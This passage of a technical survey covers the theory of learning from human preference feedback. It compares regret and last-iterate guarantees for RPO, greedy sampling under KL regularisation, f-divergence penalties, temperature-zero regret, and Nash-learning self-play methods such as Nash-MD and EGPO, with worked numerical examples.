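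If PR-LSVI can query preferences in every round, the part of its regret bound that grows with T is of order d³H^(5/2)√((κ + B²)T), where B bounds the norm of the weight vector. RPO's bound has d^(3/2) in place of d³ and covers any decision process for which an RL oracle exists. This comparison somewhat favours RPO, because PR-LSVI's regret includes the regret from learning how the environment works, which RPO leaves to the oracle.

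PR-LSVI's bound also contains a term of order d^(17/2)H^(11/2)(κ + B²)^(3/2) that doesn't depend on T. With d = H = 10 and the unstated constant set to 1, this term is at least 10¹⁴. Wu and Sun add the two gaps instead of averaging them, so regret can reach at most 20 per round, and the bound is uninformative for runs shorter than about five trillion rounds. For nonlinear models, Wu and Sun propose a second algorithm that draws the rewards and transitions from a Bayesian posterior, and bound its regret on average over the prior.

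### The Cartpole experiment

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested RPO on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright by moving left and right. The simulator's built-in reward function supplied the preferences in place of people. Each run had 30 rounds, with 30 steps of PPO per policy update. The basic version used five comparisons per round, so a run needed at most 150 labels. They repeated each experiment 10 times.

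The basic version, a batched version without optimal design, and LRPO-OD all reached rewards competitive with those of PPO trained on the true reward when α = 1. LRPO-OD reached the highest reward and used significantly fewer labels than the others.

An appendix reports the same test with α = 0. The output policies were again competitive with PPO, and LRPO-OD again needed the fewest labels, but the policies used during training performed poorly. This pattern matches the two theorems. In this experiment, setting α = 0 worsened performance during training without clearly improving the final policy, since α = 1 also produced good policies by the last round.

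The baseline queried the true reward about 4.9 million times, so RPO's 150 binary labels are a large reduction. But RPO still needed 900 PPO steps in simulation to compute its policies. The experiments also replaced the theoretical b_t with 0.01 + max(1, log t), which stays below 3.5 over 30 rounds, so the results don't test the cautious exploration that the theorems assume. The task is also simple and the feedback synthetic, as the paper acknowledges.

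### Whether one algorithm can do both

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether a single algorithm could achieve both guarantees without separate settings. A regret bound also bounds the suboptimality of the uniform mixture of the iterates, so α = 1 is already enough if a mixture is acceptable as the output policy.

Obtaining a single policy is harder. With α = 1, the proof controls errors only on the pairs the learner compared, so it gives no bound for the policy that is optimal under the average estimate. It also gives no bound for π_T, because that policy depends on one random draw.

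Switching between the settings during a run doesn't achieve the best rates for both criteria. Each round with α = 0 can add a constant amount to regret, so keeping regret to order √T limits the learner to about √T such rounds. The labels from those rounds alone guarantee suboptimality of order T^(−1/4). After a million rounds that is about 0.03, ignoring constants, compared with 0.001 at the 1/√T rate. With T^(2/3) rounds at α = 0, the suboptimality bound improves to T^(−1/3), or 0.01, but the regret bound rises from 1,000 to 10,000.

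## KL-regularised objectives: when one algorithm meets both criteria

When the goal is plain reward, randomised preference optimisation needs one setting for low regret and another for a good output policy. Most of this conflict disappears under the KL-regularised objective. The KL penalty keeps every policy random, so the learner continues to explore even if it follows its current reward estimate without adding an exploration bonus or random draws. Its regret still grows only logarithmically.

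### The gap as a KL divergence

On any single prompt, a policy falls short of the regularised optimum π*_η by 1/η times its KL divergence from π*_η. Averaging over prompts gives

gap(π) = (1/η) E[KL(π ‖ π*_η)].

Now suppose the learner uses the policy that would be optimal if its estimate r̂ were correct. Let e(a) = r̂(a) − r(a) be the error for response a. Wu and colleagues, adapting a lemma by Zhao and colleagues, show that

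gap ≤ η E[e(a)²],

where the average is over responses from a policy that is optimal for some reward between r and r̂. When the errors are small, the gap is close to η/2 times the variance of e(a) under π*_η.

The bound is quadratic because the policy changes smoothly with the estimate. The gap is never negative and is zero when the estimate is exact, so its slope there is zero and small errors have only a second-order effect. In the running example with η = 1 and a uniform reference policy, overestimating B's reward by 0.1 gives a gap of 0.0012. Overestimating it by 0.2 gives 0.0049, about four times as much. Under the plain reward, the policy switches from A to B once the error passes 0.1, and the gap jumps from zero to 0.1.

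Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√n after n comparisons, so their squares shrink like 1/n and sum to about log T over T rounds. This is consistent with the √T lower bound for plain reward, whose hard case has two responses with rewards about 1/√T apart. A learner that can't tell them apart may lose 1/√T in every round. Under the regularised objective, if the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability and η is well below √T, a learner that treats them as equal loses only about η/(8T) per round.

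### Greedy sampling

The penalty also limits how far any policy can move from the reference policy. The regularised optimum for a reward r has π(a)/π₀(a) = e^(ηr(a))/Z. If every reward lies between −B and B for some constant B, then e^(ηr(a)) and Z both lie between e^(−ηB) and e^(ηB), so

e^(−2ηB) ≤ π(a)/π₀(a) ≤ e^(2ηB).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limits are e^(−η) and e^η. Every iterate can therefore give any response that the reference policy can give. With η = 1 and a uniform reference policy, each iterate answers C at least 12% of the time, however low C's estimated reward. With η = 10, this minimum falls to about one answer in 66,000.

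Wu and colleagues' algorithm, greedy sampling, relies on this built-in exploration. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. It draws one response from its current policy π_t and another from the reference policy, and obtains a label.
2. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood to all the labels so far.
3. It uses the regularised optimum for the fitted reward as its next policy.

"Greedy" means that the learner takes its estimate at face value, not that it always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. The theorem assumes N candidate reward functions with values between 0 and 1, one of which is true. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most

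4η e^(2η+1) · d_E · log(NT/δ),

where the eluder dimension d_E measures how much new comparisons can still reveal after the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues describe this as O(log T) regret. For linear rewards, d_E itself grows like d log T, which makes the bound of order log² T. That is still far below √T in a long run.

The proof first subtracts the average error under the reference policy from every error, which is possible because a constant shift in reward doesn't change the policy. Only errors in the reward difference between a response and a reference response then matter, and the learner measures these differences. Because the ratios are bounded, the proof can replace the intermediate policy in the quadratic bound with π_t, which introduces a factor of e^(2η). The eluder dimension then limits the sum of the squared uncertainties.

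This regret counts only π_t, like Xiong and colleagues' main-agent regret. The second response comes from the reference policy, which never improves. In the running example with η = 1, the reference policy has a gap of 0.089, so regret averaged over both policies grows linearly, by at least 0.0445 per round.

### A bound for the last iterate

The regret proof bounds each round's gap by ηe^(2η) times a squared uncertainty, but it bounds only the sum of these squared uncertainties, so the one in the last round could still be large. The regret theorem therefore guarantees a gap of order (log T)/T, ignoring other factors, for a random iterate or the mixture of all iterates, but not for π_T.

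The same ingredients can give a bound for every round, although the theorem doesn't state one. The argument has three steps:

1. Every past policy gave each response at least e^(−η) times its reference probability. For any candidate reward, the expected squared error on a past comparison is therefore at least e^(−η) times its value for two reference responses.
2. With high probability, the expected squared errors of the fitted reward, added up over all t past rounds, are at most of order log(Nt/δ). Its mean squared error on two reference responses is therefore at most of order e^η log(Nt/δ)/t.
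3. The intermediate policy in the quadratic bound differs from the reference policy by a factor of at most e^η. The next policy's gap is therefore at most of order ηe^(2η) log(Nt/δ)/t.

By a union bound over rounds, this holds in every round at once, which gives a uniform last-iterate guarantee at a rate of about 1/t. That is faster than the 1/√t limit that Liu, Wang and colleagues prove for reward without the KL penalty. Their limit doesn't apply here because this penalty changes how the gap depends on estimation errors.

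The argument also works if both responses come from π_t, with e^(3η) in place of e^(2η). Averaged regret then equals the regret of π_t, so summing the bounds shows that it is at most of order log² T. One algorithm with one setting therefore has low regret under both definitions and a good last iterate.

The 1/t rate doesn't even require the learner to update its policy during training. Wu and colleagues also analyse a fixed set of m comparisons. If both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, the policy fitted at the end has a gap of at most

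6η e^(2η+1) log(N/δ)/m.

With η = 1, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1,200/m, which gives a gap of 0.01 after about 120,000 comparisons. Halving the gap doubles the number of comparisons, rather than quadrupling it as under plain reward.

### Constants that grow exponentially

The regret bound's leading constant, 4ηe^(2η+1), is about 80 at η = 1, 1.2 million at η = 5 and 53 billion at η = 10. Wu and colleagues' main theorem gives the exponential factor as e^η, but their detailed proof gives e^(2η+1). For preferences without a scalar reward, the constant in the proof grows like e^(9η). The best penalty weights reported for InstructGPT correspond to an η of 50 to 100, where these bounds are too large to be useful in practice.

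The constants in the theorem's bound can greatly overstate the difficulty of an easy problem. Suppose a learner on the A, B, C prompt compares m pairs drawn from the uniform reference policy and then computes the regularised optimum for η = 10. A standard large-sample calculation gives an expected gap of about 13/m, while the theorem's bound, with N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, is about 780 billion/m. The uniform policy draws A and B often, so the learner can measure the difference between them without an exponential delay.

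A greedy learner can take exponentially long to see the best response if the reference policy rarely gives it. Suppose the reference policy gives response D with probability e^(−η). D has reward 1 or 0, and all other responses have reward 0. Until D appears in a comparison, both possibilities fit the labels equally well. If the learner breaks the tie in favour of 0, its policy equals the reference policy, and D takes about e^η/2 rounds to appear. With η = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds, each with a gap of about 0.069 if D's reward is 1.

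An optimistic learner would start by estimating D's reward as 1, and so would answer D about half the time from the start. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factors are necessary, but this example shows that greedy sampling can't avoid them entirely if it may break ties either way.

Their experiments don't test this regime. They use random problems with six actions and mostly η = 1, repeated five times. Greedy sampling's regret grows at nearly the same rate as that of optimistic algorithms and ends slightly higher. Further tests with η = 2 and η = 3 also converge.

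### Other penalties

The same research group extends the analysis to other penalties. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, replace the KL divergence with

D_f(π ‖ π₀) = E[f(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x))], with a drawn from π₀,

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL penalty. Developers have reasons to try others: a mixture of chi-squared and KL penalties, for example, can make it harder for a policy to exploit errors in the reward model.

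The first of their two algorithms is optimistic. It compares responses from the current and previous policies and adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward. Its regret is at most of order

η · C_f · d_E · log(NT/δ),

where C_f is the largest value of 1/(u f″(u)) over the density ratios u = π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) that can occur.

| Penalty | f(u) | 1/(u f″(u)) |
|---|---|---|
| KL, as used so far | u log u | 1 |
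| Forward KL | −log u | u |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | 1 + u |
| Chi-squared plus KL | u log u + (u − 1)² | 1/(1 + 2u) |

For the usual KL penalty, C_f is 1, so the bound grows linearly in η rather than exponentially. Optimism makes this possible by ensuring that the estimate is never too low, so the squared error on the learner's own responses bounds the gap. The proof therefore avoids converting errors from one policy to another, the step that gives greedy sampling its exponential factor. For forward KL, the constant can be large if the optimal policy gives some response far more often than the reference policy does.

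The second algorithm decides what to sample using the derivative of f, which reflects how sensitive the optimal policy is to errors in the reward, and so avoids computing a bonus. The paper states a suboptimality of order 1/T for this algorithm, so the headline regret and suboptimality results are for different algorithms. However, because the penalty is convex, the uniform mixture of the optimistic algorithm's iterates also has a suboptimality gap of about (log T)/T, ignoring other factors.

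### When no candidate reward is correct

All these results assume that one of the candidate rewards is exactly right (realisability). Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. They measure misspecification by ζ, the smallest worst-case error that any candidate achieves across all prompts and responses. Their regret bounds include terms for ζ and recover the earlier guarantees when ζ is zero. But their learner observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons, and its exploration bonus requires knowing ζ in advance.

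We can use the quadratic bound to estimate how much a wrong model could add to regret. If the learner found the closest candidate, whose errors lie between −ζ and ζ, its gap would be at most ηζ²/2, because the variance of those errors is at most ζ². With ζ = 0.1 and η = 1, that is at most 0.005 per round, or 5,000 over a million rounds. More labels can't remove this error, so regret may grow linearly with the number of rounds.

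The gap also can't exceed 2ζ, since changing every reward by at most ζ changes any policy's value by at most ζ. With ζ = 0.1, this limit is tighter when η exceeds 40. The penalty therefore protects substantially against small errors under strong regularisation, but much less under the weak regularisation that developers often use.

### The same policies judged by plain reward

Logarithmic regret is measured relative to π*_η, which still sometimes gives worse responses. The table shows how much reward this loses in the running example with a uniform reference policy, and the value of the regularised objective for a policy that always answers A.

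| η | Plain reward lost per round by the regularised optimum | Regularised gap of always answering A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.821 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |

At η = 1, a learner that uses π*_η from the first round has zero regularised regret, but loses about 202,000 units of plain reward over a million rounds. At η = 5, it loses about 42,000. A learner that always answers A has zero plain regret, but its regularised regret grows linearly. For any fixed η, no learner can have sublinear regret on both measures here, because the two optimal policies differ.

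Weakening the penalty during longer runs closes the gap between the two objectives, but it also brings back the slower rate. If a* is the best response, the regularised optimum loses at most (1/η) log(1/π₀(a*)) of plain reward per round. Adding this loss to an optimistic algorithm's regularised regret gives a bound on plain regret of order

(T/η) log(1/π₀(a*)) + η log T,

leaving out the other factors. The sum is smallest when η is of order √T, apart from logarithms, which gives the familiar √T rate. With greedy sampling's exponential constant, the bound permits η to grow only like log T. Plain regret is then bounded by order T/log T, which is barely sublinear.

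The right measure depends on the purpose of the penalty. If the penalty protects qualities the reward leaves out, such as fluency, the 0.202 in the table may not be a real loss. If it only protects against errors in an estimated reward, the loss is real, and the developer should weaken the penalty as the estimate improves.

### Scoring only the top-ranked response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, evaluates the learned reward separately from the random policy it produces. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a language model's sampling is, and Kang's criterion, temperature-zero regret, removes the randomness altogether. It equals

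E[r(x, a*(x)) − r(x, â(x))],

where a*(x) is the best response to prompt x and â(x) is the one with the highest estimated reward. Both must be responses that the reference policy can give. This is ordinary simple regret under plain reward, for a policy that always gives the top-ranked response.

Which of two estimates is better can depend on the criterion. In the running example with η = 1, an estimate of (1.0, 0.5, 0) for A, B and C has a temperature-zero regret of 0 because it ranks A first, but its regularised policy has a gap of 0.018. An estimate of (1.0, 1.01, 0) has a higher temperature-zero regret, 0.1, but its regularised policy has a smaller gap, 0.0015.

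Kang studies a version of greedy sampling that draws both responses from the current policy. The expected temperature-zero regrets of its successive estimates sum to at most a constant, regardless of the length of the run. In the offline case, where all responses come from the reference policy, expected temperature-zero regret falls like e^(−cn) after n comparisons, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons.

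Both results assume realisability and a compact class of rewards that are continuous in the response. They also need a margin: under every reward in the class, and for almost every prompt, one response must lead all others by at least some fixed Δ. The proof then works as follows:

1. The margin and compactness leave only finitely many distinct ways to choose a top response for every prompt. An estimate's temperature-zero regret is therefore either zero or at least some positive constant.
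2. Any reward that makes a wrong choice must predict labels worse than the true reward by at least a fixed amount γ in expected log-loss, for pairs from the reference policy.
3. In the online case, the bounded density ratios ensure that every round retains at least a fraction e^(−4ηB) of this difference.
4. The probability that a wrong reward nevertheless fits the labels best after t rounds is at most a constant times e^(−ct). These probabilities have a finite sum, which bounds total regret.

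Exponentially small error is consistent with Bubeck and colleagues' theorem that low cumulative regret slows the search for the best arm, because Kang's learner doesn't have low plain regret. The policies that collect its data keep giving inferior responses, and in the running example at η = 1 they lose about 0.2 per round even after the learner knows the rewards. The bounded total adds up the errors of top-response policies that the learner never has to run during training, so it is closer to a series of suboptimality measurements than to the regret from collecting the data.

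The constants are again very loose. Suppose the learner knows that the rewards are either (1.0, 0.9, 0) or (0.9, 1.0, 0) and compares pairs from a uniform reference policy. About 3,500 comparisons are enough to identify the better of A and B with 95% confidence. Kang's offline bound falls below 0.1, the largest possible loss here, only after about 750 million comparisons. For pairwise comparisons, the online bound has an additional factor of order e^(8ηB).

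### How restrictive the margin is

Requiring a margin for every reward in the class rules out the standard linear model in any interesting case, though Kang describes the conditions as minor and realistic. If a class includes (1.0, 0.9, 0), (0.9, 1.0, 0) and everything between them, it also includes (0.95, 0.95, 0), which has no single best response. More generally, if the margin always holds, a small change to a reward can't change its best response. In a connected class, such as linear rewards with weights in a ball, all rewards must therefore have the same best response, so the learner knows it before collecting any labels.

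In many linear problems, a margin at the true reward alone should be enough for the error to fall exponentially with the number of comparisons. The learner ranks the best response first once every estimated reward is within less than half the margin of its true value, and the chance that any estimate is further off falls exponentially. The constants depend on the true reward. If the margin can be arbitrarily small, the worst-case rate for plain suboptimality is again 1/√n.

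Kang's simulation supports this weaker condition. It uses the same type of problem as Wu and colleagues, with six actions and five-dimensional prompts. Kang acknowledges that it violates the theorem's margin condition, because the fitted class includes a reward function that scores all actions equally. The true reward does have a margin of 0.27, because Kang generated random problems until one had a margin of at least 0.2 on all 20,000 possible prompts. This took 47 attempts, which suggests that such margins are uncommon even in a toy problem.

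In 50 online runs of 200 rounds for each of η = 1, 2 and 3, temperature-zero regret fell almost to zero before round 100, and cumulative regret then levelled off. In the offline test, Kang fitted an exponential curve and a 1/n curve to the average error between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. The exponential curve explained 87.5% of the variation in the logarithm of the error, and the 1/n curve explained 65.6%. Part of that difference arises because the exponential curve has two adjustable parameters and the 1/n curve has only one.

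### Whether anyone deploys the top-ranked response

A language model trained with a KL penalty normally samples from its policy instead of giving the response with the highest estimated reward. In the running example at η = 1, a learner that knows the rewards perfectly has no temperature-zero regret, but its regularised policy still answers C 16% of the time, and users of that policy lose 0.202 on average.

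Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero doesn't solve this either. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With η = 10 and perfectly known rewards, the regularised optimum gives B about 75% of the time, so B is its most likely response even though A has the higher reward. Sampling at temperature zero also picks the most likely token at each step, which may not produce the most likely complete response.

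The criterion fits best when a service generates several candidates and uses the learned reward model to choose among them, which is one reason Kang gives for studying the top-ranked response. But the service can choose only from the candidates it has sampled. With the uniform reference policy and η = 1, the regularised optimum answers A 44% of the time, so in about 10% of cases none of four samples is A. The service then has to return B or C, even if its reward model is perfect.

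## Intransitive preferences: average against last iterate in self-play

The guarantees for scalar rewards assume one best policy, which the learner approaches as its estimate improves. If people's preferences form a cycle, every response loses to some other. The learner must then look for a policy that no opponent can beat, and self-play may never converge to one.

### A cycle among three responses

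Suppose three equally large groups of annotators compare responses X, Y and Z. The first group ranks them X, Y, Z from best to worst, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. A randomly chosen annotator prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each with probability 2/3. Every annotator is consistent, but no rewards can produce these combined preferences, because X's reward would have to exceed Y's, Y's exceed Z's, and Z's exceed X's.

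A developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to such data. If the first group grows to 34%, the others shrink to 33% each, and every pair is compared equally often, the fitted model gives X a slightly higher reward than Y or Z. The policy with the highest fitted reward then always answers X, although 66% of annotators prefer Z to X. If the second group has 34% instead, the policy always answers Y. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar population to argue for a policy that mixes the responses and changes only gradually with the sizes of the groups.

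Methods that allow for intransitive preferences replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same data. The preference model ranked 94.8% of reasoning pairs correctly on a public benchmark, against 87.8% for the Bradley–Terry reward model. The two differed by less than two percentage points in the other three categories. These results favour preference models but don't establish that the preferences were intransitive, since seeing both responses at once may make errors easier to spot.

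### The Nash policy and the duality gap

Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a response from π beats one from π′, averaged over prompts. In the preference game, one player chooses π to maximise this probability and the other chooses π′ to minimise it. A Nash policy solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

The game is symmetric, so a Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any opponent. On the cycle, this policy gives each response with probability 1/3.

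The duality gap takes the place of suboptimality:

DualGap(π) = max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − min over π″ of P(π ≻ π″).

The duality gap of a policy π is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is a Nash policy. Because the game is symmetric, the gap equals twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate against π exceeds one half. A policy that always answers X loses to Z two times in three, so its duality gap is 1/3. Some theorists report half this value, the one-sided gap.

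If a scalar reward exists, always giving the highest-reward response is a Nash policy. On the A, B, C prompt, always answering A has a duality gap of zero and always answering B has a gap of 0.05.

### The average converges while the last iterate drifts

In self-play, the learner improves its policy against its own current version. Multiplicative weights is a standard way to do this. It raises the probability of responses that beat the current policy and lowers the probability of those that lose to it:

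π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(s[P(y ≻ π_t) − ½]) / N_t,

where s is the step size and N_t makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the learner knows the preferences exactly and starts by answering X half the time and Y and Z a quarter of the time each. Against this policy, Z wins with probability 0.542, X with 0.5 and Y with 0.458. With s = 6, the update multiplies Z's weight by e^0.25, or 1.28, and Y's by 0.78. After normalisation, the probabilities of X, Y and Z are 0.492, 0.192 and 0.316. The table continues the run, and its last column gives the duality gap of the uniform mixture of all policies so far.

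| Updates | X | Y | Z | Gap of the current policy | Gap of the average policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.157 | 0.418 | 0.089 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.182 | 0.607 | 0.132 | 0.068 |
| 6 | 0.091 | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| 8 | 0.089 | 0.709 | 0.202 | 0.169 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.258 | 0.689 | 0.053 | 0.212 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 0.663 | 0.310 | 0.027 | 0.118 | 0.029 |
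| 14 | 0.869 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.267 | 0.028 |

The policy moves from X to Z to Y and back to X in 14 updates. By then it answers X 87% of the time, up from 50%, and its duality gap has more than tripled. The average policy's gap has fallen by two thirds.

The policy drifts outward at every step size. On the cycle, the three exponents in an update add up to zero, so the update doesn't change the product of the three weights before normalisation. The policy wins half of its comparisons with itself, so the average exponent, weighted by π_t, is also zero. Because the exponential function is convex, the new weights sum to more than 1. Normalisation divides every weight by that sum, so the product of the three probabilities shrinks in every round. The product is largest at the Nash policy, so the learner can never approach it.

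The average converges because of a different kind of regret. Hindsight regret compares the learner's win rate with that of the best single response over all rounds. Since the learner's win rate against itself is always one half, the hindsight regret for response y is

Σ [P(y ≻ π_t) − ½] = T · [P(y ≻ π̄) − ½],

where π̄ is the uniform mixture of the iterates. Low hindsight regret therefore means that no response beats the mixture by much, and the mixture's duality gap is at most 2/T times the regret.

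For the cycle and this starting policy, the standard bound on hindsight regret is log(4)/s + sT/72. With s = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 28, so the mixture's duality gap is at most 0.0055. Every iterate in the same run has a duality gap of at least 0.044, because none is closer to the Nash policy than the first, as measured by the product. The iterates' gaps therefore add up to at least 440.

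Under a scalar reward, low cumulative regret ensures that most iterates are good, so the mixture is good too. In a game, the mixture can be good even when every policy in it is bad, in which case picking a random iterate or the best checkpoint doesn't help.

Deploying the mixture takes a lot of resources when the policies are language models. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 10,000 checkpoints would need 140 terabytes. The service would also have to load a randomly chosen checkpoint for each answer. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call averaging prohibitive for this reason.

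### Regularisation pulls the last iterate inward

A KL penalty towards a reference policy π₀ can stop the drift. The regularised game replaces P(π ≻ π′) with

P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) + β KL(π′ ‖ π₀),

where β is the penalty weight, written 1/η in earlier sections. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

With the penalty, each self-play update also moves the log-probabilities a fraction sβ of the way towards those of the reference policy. For small steps, this inward pull is proportional to s, while the outward drift is only proportional to s². On the cycle with a uniform reference policy, the Nash policy stays uniform. With s = 6 and β = 0.1, each update near the Nash policy reduces the distance to it by about 30%, whereas without the penalty the distance increases.

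The penalty also changes the equilibrium, unless the reference policy is already a Nash policy. Suppose π₀ is the policy that answers X half the time. With β = 0.1, the regularised Nash policy answers X, Y and Z with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.23 and 0.35. Its duality gap in the original game is 0.063, not much better than the reference policy's 0.083. With β = 0.01, the gap falls to about 0.005, but a weaker penalty also makes self-play slower and less stable.

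A moving reference avoids this trade-off. The learner solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and solves again. With β = 0.1, each pass on the cycle reduces the remaining distance to the original game's Nash policy by roughly a quarter, so ten passes leave about 5% of it. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called COMAL that works this way. However, after several moves nothing ties the policy to the original model. If the penalty is there to preserve fluency or safety, the learner should keep the reference fixed.

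### Algorithms with a last-iterate guarantee

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, changes the opponent as well as the starting point of each update. It first forms a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies,

π_t^mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−sβ) · π₀(y)^(sβ),

and then takes a multiplicative-weights step from this mixture, using win rates against the mixture instead of against π_t. On the cycle with the same settings and a uniform reference, this reduces the distance by about 54% per update instead of 30%. The general proof shows that

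KL(π*_β ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − sβ) KL(π*_β ‖ π_t) + 2s²,

where π*_β is the regularised Nash policy. A constant step size leaves an error of up to 2s/β, so the learner shrinks its steps in proportion to 1/t. The last iterate then satisfies

KL(π*_β ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)).

For β = 0.1, the bound on the KL divergence falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 updates. By Pinsker's inequality, this guarantees only that no opponent's win rate is more than 0.07 higher against π_T than against π*_β. Reducing 0.07 to 0.01 takes about 4 million updates, because the KL bound shrinks as 1/T and the win-rate bound only as 1/√T.

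Munos and colleagues tested neural-network versions on summarising Reddit posts, with a large language model as the judge. Nash-MD with a small share of the reference policy in the opponent won 59% of comparisons with plain self-play and 60% with a reward-based RLHF model. They warn that the RLHF comparison isn't fair, because the two methods use different learned models. A policy trained only against the initial model won 15% of comparisons with the RLHF model. A related method trains against an opponent that uses a moving average of past network weights. Its averaged policy won 48% of comparisons with the last iterate at one averaging rate and 66% at another. Averaging weights isn't the same as mixing policies, so these results don't directly test the theory of averages.

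*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), or INPO, samples both responses from the current policy, labels the pairs, and finds the next policy by regression. It returns the last policy. Zhou and colleagues list its rate in the regularised game as 1/T, but point out that the proof assumes every iterate stays close to the reference policy, which nobody has verified. They credit *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), or MPO, with a faster, linear rate, meaning that every update reduces the error by a constant factor. They say that MPO eventually converges in the original game too, but without a known rate.

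Zhou and colleagues' own algorithm, EGPO, uses the extragradient method, which looks ahead before each update:

1. The learner takes a trial step from π_t, using win rates against π_t.
2. It returns to π_t and takes the real step, using win rates against the trial policy.

The learner counteracts the circling by responding to the policy its opponent is about to play. The last iterate's distance from the regularised Nash policy shrinks like (1 − sβ)^T. In the original game, with a uniform reference policy and a small enough β, the duality gap is at most ε after about 1/ε updates, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of responses.

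The theorem requires s to be at most 1/(β + 2K + 1), where K is the number of possible responses. With K = 3 and β = 0.1, the KL bound halves about every 49 updates. With a million responses, it halves about every 14 million updates, and a language model has far more than a million possible responses.

Tiapkin and colleagues study policies with general parameters, such as neural networks. They prove last-iterate convergence for simple self-play only when the penalty is strong enough. To remove this condition, they add a second penalty, with weight b, for moving away from the previous outer step's policy, and approximately solve the resulting inner game. The original reference stays fixed, so unlike COMAL this method still solves the regularised game. Each outer step divides the KL bound by 1 + β/(2b), apart from the error in solving the inner game. A larger b makes the inner games easier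 to solve but slows progress. With b = 10β, halving the bound takes about 14 outer steps. Mirror-prox methods approximate such a step with two best-response updates.

The table assumes exact preferences and leaves out logarithms.

| Method | Game it solves | Rate | Policy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Original | 1/√T | Average |
| Nash-MD | Regularised | 1/T | Last |
| INPO | Regularised | 1/T, if iterates stay near the reference | Last |
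| MPO | Regularised; original without a rate | (1 + sβ)^(−T) | Last |
| EGPO | Regularised | (1 − sβ)^T | Last |
| EGPO with small β | Original | 1/T | Last |
| Proximal point | Regularised | (1 + β/(2b))^(−k) after k outer steps | Last |

The first row and the small-β row measure the duality gap, and the others measure KL divergence from the regularised Nash policy.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives another mirror-descent method with a last-iterate guarantee. It also suggests that a penalty for moving away from the current policy is necessary for exponentially fast convergence under general preferences.

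### What the head-to-head tests compared

Zhou and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on safety-related prompts for 10 epochs, treating a separate preference model as the true preferences. EGPO's two selected checkpoints won 77% of comparisons with the reference policy, while Nash-MD won 73% and MPO won 70–72%. In direct comparisons, EGPO won 53–56% against Nash-MD and 51–53% against MPO. MPO did worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but narrowly beat Nash-MD directly, which is a sign of intransitive preferences.

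The comparison used each algorithm's two best checkpoints, judged by win rate against the reference policy. For EGPO, these came from epochs 5 and 8, before the end of training. The results therefore don't test the last-iterate guarantee, though they do support EGPO as a training method.

Tiapkin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with a practical version of their method, Nash Prox, that replaces the previous outer policy with a moving average of network weights. A larger Gemma model judged the outputs, and Nash Prox won 53% of comparisons with online DPO and 56% with Online IPO, the self-play method it builds on. They left out Nash-MD and EGPO because each configuration would have taken around 1,000 GPU-hours. They included both in a small synthetic game with a neural-network policy, where Nash Prox reached the lowest suboptimality. All the other methods, including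 EGPO, sometimes got worse during training.

### From exact preferences to human labels

The rates for these optimisers describe how many updates, rather than human labels, an algorithm needs to solve a game whose win probabilities it can look up. A developer who can only ask annotators also has to estimate those probabilities.

In Zhou and colleagues' theorem, noise with variance parameter σ² in the estimates adds a term of 4σ² log(3K)/β to the KL bound, and this term doesn't shrink with more updates. A single yes-or-no label can have σ² = 1/4, which makes the term about 22 when K = 3 and β = 0.1. Reducing it to 0.01 by averaging takes about 2,200 labels per estimate. EGPO needs an estimate for each of the three responses in both of its steps, so each update takes about 13,000 labels.

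Tiapkin and colleagues count comparisons directly. For a single prompt, their method reaches a one-sided gap of ε after on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. With many prompts, it may need on the order of 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 comparisons for a single prompt and 100 million for many. Both bounds apply to the last policy, up to an error from the limits of the neural network.

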